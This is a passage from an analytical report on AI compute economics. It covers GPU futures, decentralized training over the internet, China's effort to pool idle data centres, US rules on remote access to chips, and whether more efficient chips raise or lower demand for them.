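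Many large clusters don't need this help because they already have a tenant on a long contract. Smaller neoclouds that rent by the hour would gain more, but to hedge 1,000 GPUs for three years, a neocloud would have to find buyers for 36,000 monthly contracts. Cheaper loans also can't produce more chips when factories are at their limit, and SemiAnalysis described shortages of both advanced chip-making capacity and memory in spring 2026.

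Futures could also reduce hoarding. A company with 64 idle H100s could give them up and buy futures in case rents are higher when it needs GPUs again. If it later rents 64 for a month and the price has risen by 50 cents per GPU-hour, the futures pay about $23,000. But in the earlier hoarding example, the company stood to lose $1 million if it couldn't find any GPUs, and cash-settled futures don't secure GPUs. Architect's plan to convert futures into GPU time could, if someone has GPUs free to deliver. A public price index might persuade some owners to rent out idle chips by showing them what they could earn, but that doesn't require futures.

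Badly designed futures could reduce supply. The CFTC asks what would stop a provider from moving an index by changing its advertised rates or withholding capacity from the marketplaces the index covers. A provider that had bought 10,000 contracts would gain $730,000 for every 10 cents the index rose, so it might profit from leaving some GPUs idle. Most providers would instead sell futures to protect their rental income, and would gain on those contracts if the index fell, but the basic contract doesn't prevent them from buying. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, warns that prices are easier to move when few people are trading.

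Wilson says Silicon Data's indices are hard to manipulate because they use data from many neoclouds and from Compute Exchange, a GPU marketplace. Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange, and Carmen Li runs both companies, so the CFTC has good reason to want independent checks.

If futures persuade lenders to finance more clusters, more of the financial system will depend on GPU rents. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* warns that losses in the heavily indebted AI industry could then spread more easily. A neocloud can sell futures to protect itself against falling rents, but when rents fall, the buyer of the contract has to pay.

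## Can scattered and older machines do serious AI work?

Rental markets deal mostly in chips already in data centres. Many other GPUs sit in gaming PCs, workstations and university servers, and peer-to-peer compute networks try to pool them over the internet. These networks have trained working language models, but with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading models. The largest of these training runs in 2026 used modern data-centre chips, not spare home computers.

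### Too much data for a home connection

Machines that train a model together normally have to share their corrections to it after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the corrections total 20 gigabytes, and the usual method of averaging them requires each machine to send about twice that amount (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., *Agora*, 2026).

The table's last column assumes a trillion training tokens and 8.4 million tokens per step. The home speed is a typical upload speed from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

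| Connection | Speed | Time to send 40 GB | Time for 120,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight 400-gigabit links | 3,200 Gbit/s | 0.1 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| Good office connection | 1 Gbit/s | 5.3 minutes | 1.2 years |
| Home connection | 60 Mbit/s | 89 minutes | 20 years |

### Many local steps, one shared update

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the machines exchange data much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe the method. Each site, which can be one machine or a whole cluster, starts with the same model and its own share of the data. It trains for several hundred steps without contacting the others, then works out how far its parameters have moved. The system averages these changes over all k sites:

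average change = (1 ÷ k) × sum of (shared parameters − site's parameters)

It uses the average to update the shared model and carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. Every site then downloads the new model and starts again.

With 500 local steps per update, the sites communicate 1/500 as often. Over the home connection in the table, they would need 240 exchanges instead of 120,000, which cuts the time from 20 years to 15 days.

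The sites' copies of the model diverge between updates, which can make the model worse. But in the main test by Douillard and colleagues, with eight sites and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo did better than ordinary training on the same amount of data, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02 against 15.30. The largest model they tested had only 400 million parameters.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models with 30 local steps per update. With eight sites, the prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a 35-million-parameter model, but 1.1% higher for a 2.4-billion-parameter one. With two sites, the larger model did slightly better than with ordinary training.

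Even a 1.1% difference in error matters, because error falls slowly as compute grows. In the ordinary runs, lowering the error by 5.4% took about 3.4 times the compute, so making up 1.1% would take roughly a quarter more. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single cluster. The 10,000-site figure extrapolates the trend far beyond the eight sites that Charles and colleagues tested.

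### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Machines at one time | Training operations | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | Computing 94.5% of the time; MFU about 22% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors' machines and 44 of the company's own | 3.1 × 10²² | MFU 24% |

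INTELLECT-1 came from Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training over the internet. Only approved participants could join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates.

Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B. Participants sent only their largest changes to the model, rounded to 2 bits, and kept the rest to add to later updates. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That is an achievement given that Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% with nearly twice as much training data, though Llama 2 dates from 2023.

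The 94.5% is the share of time spent computing, not MFU. The published batch size and round length imply that each participant did about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second while computing. That is 24% of the peak speed of eight B200s, or 22% with the pauses included.

Covenant's internet links were also probably faster than reported. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second and downloads to 500. Even after compression, each participant had to upload about 2 gigabytes and download as much from each of the others. At those speeds, an exchange would take about 12 minutes, and the GPUs would be computing only 62% of the time. The limits may have been in megabytes a second, not megabits.

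Pluralis-8B is a better test of scattered hardware because Pluralis, the company that organised it, admitted mainly consumer GPUs. The company split the model into seven stages so that each machine held only a few layers. Without compression, the results for 4,096 tokens would take more than three seconds to pass between stages at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis designed the model so that these results could be compressed 100-fold. With this compression, a typical contributor's machine spent 0.14 seconds communicating for every 0.28 seconds of computing.

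Per unit of peak speed, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable model did on a cluster of H100s. Its prediction error stayed close to that of a centralised run, but both used the same compressed design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compression harmed the model.

The pooled GPUs had a combined peak speed of only about 40 H100s. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines, which reached an MFU of 36% to 39%. The middle stages, which included the contributors' machines, reached 19% to 22%, partly because Pluralis kept extra machines there in case others left. If Pluralis's machines in the middle stages were as fast as its machines in the first, contributors supplied the equivalent of about 18 H100s, less than half of the total.

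The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory and a 703-megabit download connection, so many were probably workstations or rented servers rather than ordinary home computers.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B's training compute falls within Epoch AI's range for those runs, and Pluralis-8B used about a fifteenth as much as Covenant. Epoch AI had found that the compute used in such runs was growing 20-fold a year, but Covenant used only about 1.6 times as much as Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained in 2025.

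Large companies also use these methods, but between their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen company sites, which would spread the demand for electricity but wouldn't use any spare home computers.

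Google's version could still help with older chips, because slower chips don't hold back faster ones. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each cluster trains at its own speed, and a central program merges the updates that arrive in time. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, splitting them into 16 independent groups raised goodput from 40% to 86%. Google trained real models of up to 9 billion parameters this way.

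### Checking work from strangers

A stranger's machine can return wrong results because it is faulty, or because its owner wants payment without doing the work. Early volunteer projects avoided the problem by admitting only approved people. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one such project, which took 22 days to finish a job that would have taken a server with eight older V100 GPUs over three months. The project's organisers assumed every result was correct.

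Covenant's organisers tested the results instead. Their program applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether predictions improved on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. An update trained on the assigned text should help more with that text, while a copied one may not. The program tested only some participants in each round to save time. It also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate.

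This openness wastes some compute. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting updates but only 16.9 contributed to the model, because the program rejected some updates and kept extra participants ready as replacements. If the participants whose updates went unused were computing at the same rate, the MFU of the whole pool was closer to 15% than 22%.

Pluralis checked machines before they joined, including whether they were running an unmodified copy of its software. Approved machines got a signed credential that expired unless Pluralis renewed it. Anyone could apply, but the company controlled who took part.

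For simpler jobs, a network can redo a random sample of the work. If a share f of a machine's answers is fake and the network rechecks n of them, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of a machine's answers are fake, rechecking 30 of them at random catches the cheating 96% of the time. If the machine produced 1,000 answers, that adds only 3% to the work. Different GPUs can round numbers differently, so the checker has to allow for small differences between honest results.

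### Jobs that need little communication

Scattered machines are better suited to writing the sample answers for reinforcement learning. Each machine downloads the model, works on problems by itself and sends back text, which is far smaller than a set of corrections. If a machine drops out, the system loses only that machine's unfinished answers. If training is asynchronous, the machines can also keep working while a new version of the model downloads.

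Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on scattered machines. More than 800 machines took part, and generating answers used four times as much compute as training on them, according to Epoch AI. But Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, which suggests that scattered machines weren't the best choice even for a company that specialises in them.

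Batch inference has the same advantages. If a PC disconnects while sorting documents, another can take over its share, whereas a chatbot user would have to wait for a reply.

A machine's memory limits which models it can handle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 gigabytes, far more than the 24 on a high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. Plain DiLoCo doesn't remove this limit, because every site must hold the whole model. Running the trained model takes 20 gigabytes at 16-bit precision or 5 at 4-bit, so small models fit easily.

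Gaming cards are also better suited to generating text than to training, because generating text depends mostly on memory speed. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's arithmetic speed but nearly a third of its memory speed.

Private data is harder to handle because a machine's owner may be able to read whatever it processes. That doesn't matter for public documents or maths problems, but it rules out most medical records. Pluralis splits the model so that no single contributor has all of it. This protects the model more than the user, since the machine that runs the first layers still has to receive the user's text.

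### Electricity

Six RTX 4090s do about as much arithmetic as one H100, but at full power they draw 2,700 watts, while the H100 draws 700. If they also work at 63% of a data centre's efficiency, they use about six times as much electricity as the H100 for the same work. An A100 uses about 1.8 times as much electricity as an H100 for the same arithmetic.

Spare cards can still be economic. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the RTX 4090s would use about 64 cents of electricity to match an H100-hour, which cost $2.95 to rent in late November 2026. Their owners have already paid for the cards, so they could charge much less than a data centre and still cover the electricity. Home machines also don't need a new data-centre grid connection, which helps if those connections limit supply.

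### How much could they add?

There is no good count of suitable spare GPUs, so the numbers of machines and the shares of owners in this table are guesses. The table also assumes that each machine is available half the time and works at 63% of a data centre's efficiency.

| Hardware | Number of GPUs | Speed relative to an H100 | Share of owners taking part | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
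| High-end gaming and workstation GPUs | 10 million | One sixth | 1% to 10% | 5,000 to 53,000 |
| Older A100s | 1 million | One third | 10% to 50% | 11,000 to 53,000 |

The total is between about 16,000 and 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The higher figure is about a third of the capacity of Colossus 1.

Past projects point towards the lower end for home machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, equal to the peak speed of about 2,500 H100s. Pluralis turned away most applicants, but applications came from only 612 distinct internet addresses. If all 612 had taken part at once with machines like those Pluralis admitted, they would have added the peak speed of roughly 180 H100s.

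Paying contributors could attract far more hardware. Epoch AI points to Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and concludes that today's training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. But people bought most of that equipment to earn Bitcoin, so a training network that grew the same way would add new chips rather than use spare ones.

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker" to training over the internet. Epoch AI mostly agrees, and the 2026 runs support the claim for models of moderate size. The claim that an enormous pool of spare hardware is available to join is less well supported. Epoch AI doubts that decentralized networks will gather enough compute to match the leading labs this decade.

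## Has China's effort to pool idle data centres worked?

China is trying to pool far more hardware than any peer-to-peer network, with the help of state-owned telecoms companies and national standards. By late 2026, it had linked its main computing hubs and listed most of its computing power in a database. But officials had published no figure for how much idle capacity this had brought into use.

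### How the idle capacity arose

In 2021, China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), announced "East Data, West Computing". The programme encourages companies to build data centres in western provinces, where power is cheap, to serve customers in the east. The AI boom then set off a rush. Between late 2023 and early 2024, developers announced more than 500 new data-centre projects, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*

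A Reuters review of procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that builders expected the government and state-owned firms to be their customers and paid little attention to real demand. Local officials also wanted the investment for its own sake. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes provinces competing for it with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. Shaanxi, which wasn't one of the programme's hubs, built 22 large data centres.

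Cheap power was a weak reason to build so far from customers. The Strategist gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 in the east. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the lower price saves about 5 cents an hour, or 2% of the chip's rental price in March 2026. Losing even a few per cent of its customers would cost a remote centre more than that.

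Demand also shifted away from large-scale training. Sixth Tone reports that only about a tenth of the 144 companies that registered language models in 2024 were still investing in it by 2025. Many of the others adapted existing models, typically DeepSeek's, and adapting a model takes much less computing power than training one.

### How much was idle?

The Star's *Tech war* (October 2024) gave an early warning of low utilisation, citing a government research group's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their CPU capacity. CPU use is weak evidence of how heavily AI chips are used.

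The best-known figures are from 2025. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) relays an MIT Technology Review investigation, which cited Chinese news outlets' claims that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. In July, four sources told Reuters that utilisation was around 20% to 30%. The estimates roughly agree, but it is unclear whether they refer to chips without a customer or chips without work to do.

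Two newer figures come from heads of companies that sell computing services. *从一度电到“一度算力”* (Wang and Yang, 2026) quotes Xia Lixue of Infinigence as saying that China's AI data centres average less than 60% utilisation. Fang Lei of DataCanvas says that most customers, apart from developers of large models, rarely use more than 20% of their GPU capacity for a single business purpose. If 60% of chips have a customer and customers keep them busy 20% of the time, the chips are busy 12% of the time overall. But if the 60% already measures activity, multiplying the two figures would count the same idle time twice. The "less than 60%" figure also doesn't show any improvement since 2025, because 25% would fit that description too.

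Usage also varies widely around the average. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, says that centres led by local governments or state-owned investors tend to lag behind. But CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) gives a usage rate above 80% for a centre in the eastern port city of Ningbo that serves more than 40 organisations. A local centre can be busy without a national network if it has enough customers.

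### Limits on building and a plan to connect

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment in early 2025. It tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from small computing projects. It also wanted new projects to have a purchase agreement and a minimum utilisation rate, according to Reuters. The Strategist reports that data centres were supposed to reach at least 60% utilisation, and that cities whose centres ran below 50% were not supposed to build large new ones. Sixth Tone describes the 60% as the share of data centres to bring online, which would be a much easier target because a centre can be online but barely used.

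These limits could prevent further waste, but they couldn't put existing chips to use. To do that, the industry ministry worked with China's three state telecoms companies on a network that would connect the centres and sell their surplus computing power. Under the official schedule in CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), China was to have common standards and trading platforms by 2026 and to connect nearly all public computing power by 2028. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the country's leaders made the network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water and electricity.

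The network won't work like an electricity grid for a long time. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute, described three stages in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first is a live database, which by July 2026 covered about 70% of China's computing resources. In the second, over the next five years, selected companies will begin to coordinate jobs internally and with each other. Jobs will move freely between providers only in the third stage, and Gao thinks that could take one or two decades.

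### What the network has to solve

The centres contain more than ten kinds of chip, including Nvidia's and Huawei's, which use different software and communicate in different ways. CAICT warns that moving a model from one maker's chips to another's can require rewriting a lot of code. Infinigence gets round this by adapting models to each kind of chip and selling their output by the token, so customers don't need to know which chip produced it. This suits inference, but it doesn't combine different chips into one good training cluster.

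Distance has become less of a problem. In July 2025, many western centres missed the official target of 20 milliseconds for a signal to cross the network. Wang and Yang report that by June 2026 all connections between the eight national hubs, and from every province to the hubs, met it. Chatbots can tolerate this delay, though The Strategist argues that remote centres are too slow for inference. A chatbot's user waits the extra 20 milliseconds about once per answer, because the tokens then arrive in a stream. Cloud gaming is harder because every input from the player has to make the round trip.

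Moving data has also become cheaper. Fang says that a 100-gigabit link between Jinan and Beijing cost more than a million yuan a year two years ago and now costs 200,000 to 300,000, about the cost of renting two H100s for a year at the March price. The link could move 100 terabytes in a little over two hours. Telecoms companies have also trained models across separate sites. China Unicom reports that a training run spread over 300 kilometres achieved more than 95% of a single cluster's output. These trials show that distant centres can work together, but a centre also needs the right chips and a customer who wants that much computing power.

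Prices are harder to standardise. Fang's company charges for computing in units of one hour at 312 trillion operations a second, the peak speed of an Nvidia A100. Customers pay for the computing they use, so the provider bears the cost of idle time and has a reason to fill it. But two chips with the same peak speed can produce very different numbers of tokens if one has slower memory. Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication complains in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that prices don't fall in quiet hours, so customers have no reason to move work into them.

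Someone must also take responsibility when a job fails. If customers don't know where the job ran, they can't easily tell whether the data centre, the telecoms company or the trading platform was at fault. CAICT's 2026 report covers chip identifiers and scheduling in detail but doesn't settle who compensates the customer. Fang thinks customers should combine computing power from several suppliers themselves, because they care most about the cost. They would have a separate contract with each supplier, which would make responsibility clearer, but only large customers have the engineers to combine suppliers this way.

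### Results by late 2026

Officials mostly report what they have built. In China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the industry ministry says it can now monitor computing power nationwide, more than 70 transmission channels link hubs and key regions, and it has approved 17 regional nodes. None of these figures measures how many idle chips have been put to use.

CAICT's two reports contain some local results. The H100 figures in the table are conversions by peak 16-bit speed.

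| Platform | Capacity connected | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Equal to about 18,000 H100s | Not given; includes centres in Xinjiang and Hunan |
| Shenzhen | Equal to about 17,000 H100s | Examples only, including a start-up that trained a model on chips in Guizhou |
| Wuxi | Equal to about 3,600 H100s | 17 companies, 24 million yuan in sales |
| Sichuan | Equal to about 550 H100s | Just over ten customers |

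The Shenzhen start-up used chips in western China for work from the east, as the planners had hoped. But the only sales figure, Wuxi's 24 million yuan, is small. At the March 2026 price, that would rent about 170 H100s for a year, or 5% of the platform's capacity. The true share could be higher, because Chinese chips may rent for less and the sales may cover less than a year.

Listing a chip in the database may not make it available to outside customers. Gao's 70% would have been about 1,300 EFLOPS of China's AI computing capacity in March 2026 (one EFLOPS is a quintillion operations a second). In April, CAICT said the national platform that routes jobs had gathered just over 100 EFLOPS, about 5% of the total. The two figures may describe different systems, but the gap suggests that most of the chips in the database were not yet open to outside customers.

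New construction has meanwhile added more computing power than pooling could have. China had 788 EFLOPS of capacity in June 2025. If the network had raised utilisation of all that capacity from 25% to 60%, another 276 EFLOPS would have been in use. Over the following year, China added about 1,400 EFLOPS, which would put 350 EFLOPS in use even at 25% utilisation. Better use of existing chips has also become more valuable, because the same improvement in utilisation would now bring about 765 EFLOPS into use.

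Even if utilisation has risen, the network may not be the cause. China's daily token use grew from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, and that growth would have filled some idle centres without the network. A convincing test would compare connected centres with similar unconnected ones over the same months, but nobody has published one.

### What would apply elsewhere

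Connecting chips doesn't make them suitable for customers' work. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, spent less than planned in 2025 because it couldn't buy enough GPUs, even though other companies' data centres stood idle. Dowson Tong, who runs its cloud business, told Wang and Yang that the company was still short of computing power in 2026. Tencent needs large clusters of modern chips, while many local centres have small clusters or chips that its software doesn't support. A country that counts its spare chips without sorting them by type, cluster size and location will overestimate what a pool can do.

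Pooling also can't make up for a lack of customers, because connecting underused centres doesn't create more work for them. Alibaba's Aegaeon system avoided both problems because one company controlled the chips and the software and already had requests waiting.

Some of China's difficulties are unusual. Provincial competition put many centres where few companies would have built with their own money. American export controls contributed to the mixture of chips, because Chinese companies couldn't count on buying one kind from Nvidia. Much of the idle capacity also never had a tenant, whereas customers were paying for the idle GPUs in Cast AI's sample and might not want to give them up. China's owners are probably more willing to sell, but their capacity is harder to use. The government can also order state-owned telecoms companies to build links that private investors might not pay for.

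### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also get more computing power by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, not counting the chips they rented abroad. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official figure for China at that date as 1,590 EFLOPS, which equals the peak 16-bit speed of about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and counts only leading chip models, which may explain part of the difference.

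Suppose a Chinese lab owns 10,000 H100s at home and rents another 10,000 in Malaysia. The lab can now use twice as many chips, but the number of chips in the world hasn't changed. If another tenant would have rented the Malaysian chips, that tenant has to look elsewhere. As with other rentals, the total amount of useful work rises only if the chips would have been idle or the lab does more with them than another tenant would have.

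The US government sees this kind of rental as a way round its export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that a new rule would bring remote access into line with its limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

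"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is enough to serve many customers but far fewer than the 4,096 GPUs that trained Apertus, the Swiss model. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by spreading its work over several of them. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies.

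If a data centre loses its Chinese tenant, someone else can still rent its chips. World supply falls while the chips stand empty, so a two-month gap would lose a sixth of the work they could do in a year. Supply could even rise afterwards if the Chinese company moved its work to idle chips at home. But Tencent's difficulties suggest that much of this idle capacity wouldn't suit a large AI developer, so many Chinese companies that lose access would probably have to manage with less computing power. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because BIS didn't put a figure on the computing power involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

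## Does getting more from each chip raise or lower the demand for chips?

If better software doubles the work each chip does, customers need half as many chips for the same work. But the work also gets cheaper, so they want more of it. If they want more than twice as much, they need more chips than before. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when steam engines were becoming more efficient and Britain was burning more coal. Jevons thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect that using fuel more economically would reduce consumption, as *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) recounts.

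### When chips are easy to buy

Suppose a chip costs c over its life and delivers u units of service, such as millions of tokens. If competition keeps the price of the service equal to its cost, the price is

p = c ÷ u

Customers' response depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is the same at every price, customers use

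Q = A × p^(−ε)

where A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of customers and the quality of the models. The number of chips needed is Q divided by u:

N = A × c^(−ε) × u^(ε − 1)

Doubling u therefore cuts the number of chips by 29% if ε is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if ε is 1, and raises it by 41% if ε is 1.5. The threshold is 1 because chips are the only cost here, so every dollar customers spend pays for chips. Demand for chips rises only if the lower price makes customers spend more in total.

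Economists measure the rebound effect as the share of the possible saving that extra use cancels. Doubling u could save half the chips. If it saves only 29%, the rebound is 41%. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox.

The formula assumes that sellers pass their savings on to customers, which OpenAI did only in part in July 2026. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI had used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to spread work better across machines and remove delays that left GPUs idle. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* then announced price cuts of 80% for Luna, the cheapest version of the model, and 20% for the mid-range Terra. Sol got faster but no cheaper. Competition probably contributed to the cuts, since Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. A seller without strong competitors could keep its prices the same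 and take the whole saving as profit. Its customers would then use no more than before, so if each chip did twice as much work, the seller could serve them with half the chips, though it might spend the profit on chips for training.

The formula also assumes that all costs scale with the number of chips. Electricity and building costs mostly do, but salaries and marketing don't. If chip-related costs make up 60% of the price, doubling u cuts the price by 30% instead of 50%. At an elasticity of 1.5, use then rises by 71% and the number of chips falls by 15%, whereas the simple formula gives a 41% rise in the number of chips.

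### When chips are scarce

So far, customers could buy any number of chips at the same price. In a shortage, the number of chips is fixed and the rent changes instead. Doubling u doubles the amount of service, whatever the elasticity, and the price of the service has to fall far enough for customers to want it all. That price varies as u^(−1/ε). A chip's rent is the price per unit times the number of units it delivers, so

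rent per chip varies as u^((ε − 1)/ε)

Doubling u raises rents by 26% if ε is 1.5 and halves them if ε is 0.5. The rent for an H100 would rise from SemiAnalysis' March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour to about $2.96 in the first case, and fall to about $1.18 in the second.

Real supply lies between these extremes. If chipmakers sell 1% more chips for every 1% rise in rent, doubling u raises both the number of chips and the rent by 15% when the elasticity of demand is 1.5, and cuts both by 21% when it is 0.5.

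Efficiency gains can leave chip sales unchanged for years if the shortage is severe enough. Suppose factories can make a million chips a year, owning and running a chip costs $1.20 an hour, and a shortage has pushed the rent up to $3. If ε is 0.5, doubling u cuts the rent to $1.50. Owners still make money, so they keep buying every chip the factories make. If ε is 1.5, the rent rises to $3.78, but the factories can't make more chips until they expand. Sales stay at a million a year in both cases. Owners would cut their orders only if further gains, or the new chips themselves, pushed the expected rent below $1.20.

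Large buyers were in roughly this position in mid-2026. *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* (Belt and Thomas, 2026) reports that customers had committed to about 92% of new data-centre capacity before it was built. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year and still expected to fall short of demand, according to *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026). Companies that can't get enough chips are unlikely to cancel an order because better software gets more from each chip.

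SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" and expected rents to keep rising, because AI tools were worth far more to customers than they cost. Inelastic demand makes rents climb steeply when more customers arrive. With a fixed number of chips and an elasticity of 0.5, a 50% rise in A multiplies the rent by 2.25. But doubling u would then halve the rent, undoing most of the increase. If SemiAnalysis is right about demand, better software is a greater risk to chip owners than it would be if demand were elastic.

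### Estimates of the elasticity

Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, ask whether Bitcoin mining would use less electricity if the calculations were useful, and find that the answer also depends on whether the elasticity is above about 1. The estimates they collect come from ordinary cloud computing, which researchers have studied for longer than AI, and they don't settle the matter. One study put the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, while more recent ones found 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and about 0.5 where customers could choose between spot and on-demand machines.

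For AI models, most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many developers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter's weekly records to estimate a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7 for a typical version of a model. It compares more expensive versions with cheaper ones of similar measured capability. If the more expensive versions have advantages that benchmarks miss, customers will look less sensitive to price than they are.

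An elasticity of 0.7 is also hard to reconcile with profit-maximising sellers. A seller who raised the price by 10% would lose only 6% to 7% of its sales, so it would earn more while processing fewer tokens. The true figure for a single version is therefore probably higher, unless sellers are keeping prices low to win customers.

But even a correct elasticity for one model version would overstate the response of the whole market, because a customer who switches to a cheaper rival raises that rival's use without raising total use. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 and still saw limited scope for a Jevons paradox.

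OpenAI's discounts on OpenRouter in summer 2026 show how large the effect of switching and novelty can be. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use before and during a 19-day discount. The table's last two columns are calculated from OpenRouter's figures, using the discounts that applied from the fourth day.

| Model | Discount | Tokens per day | Customers' spending | Implied elasticity |
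|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 2.2 times as much | 1.9 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.4 times as much | 1.1 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times as many | 1.1 times as much | None |

Price wasn't the only thing that changed, so the implied elasticities aren't clear evidence for the Jevons paradox. OpenAI had launched all three models less than three weeks before the discount, so customers were still trying them out. In the first six days after the discount ended, daily use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher than during it, although the price had doubled.

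The effect on total use was also much smaller. Terra and Luna together rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of OpenRouter's tokens. Their combined use rose at most 13.8-fold, so total use across all models rose by at most about a third. It would have risen by about a fifth in that time without any discount, at OpenRouter's average growth rate since early 2024.

Using more tokens doesn't necessarily require more chips either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that demand was inelastic overall, but that some very cheap models attracted so many extra tasks that people used more tokens in total. Cheap models are usually small, and if a model needs a tenth as much computing power per token, customers can use five times as many tokens with half as many chips.

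The elasticity for the whole market could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to a little above 1 in the short run. Doubling u would then cut the number of chips by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5, or raise it by 15% at 1.2. Either effect would be hard to spot in sales figures, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025.

### The DeepSeek episode

Investors had to guess the elasticity in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The model was reportedly as good as OpenAI's o1 and had cost a fraction as much to develop. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). The company lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*). A fall that large makes sense if many investors thought AI developers would now need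 far fewer chips.

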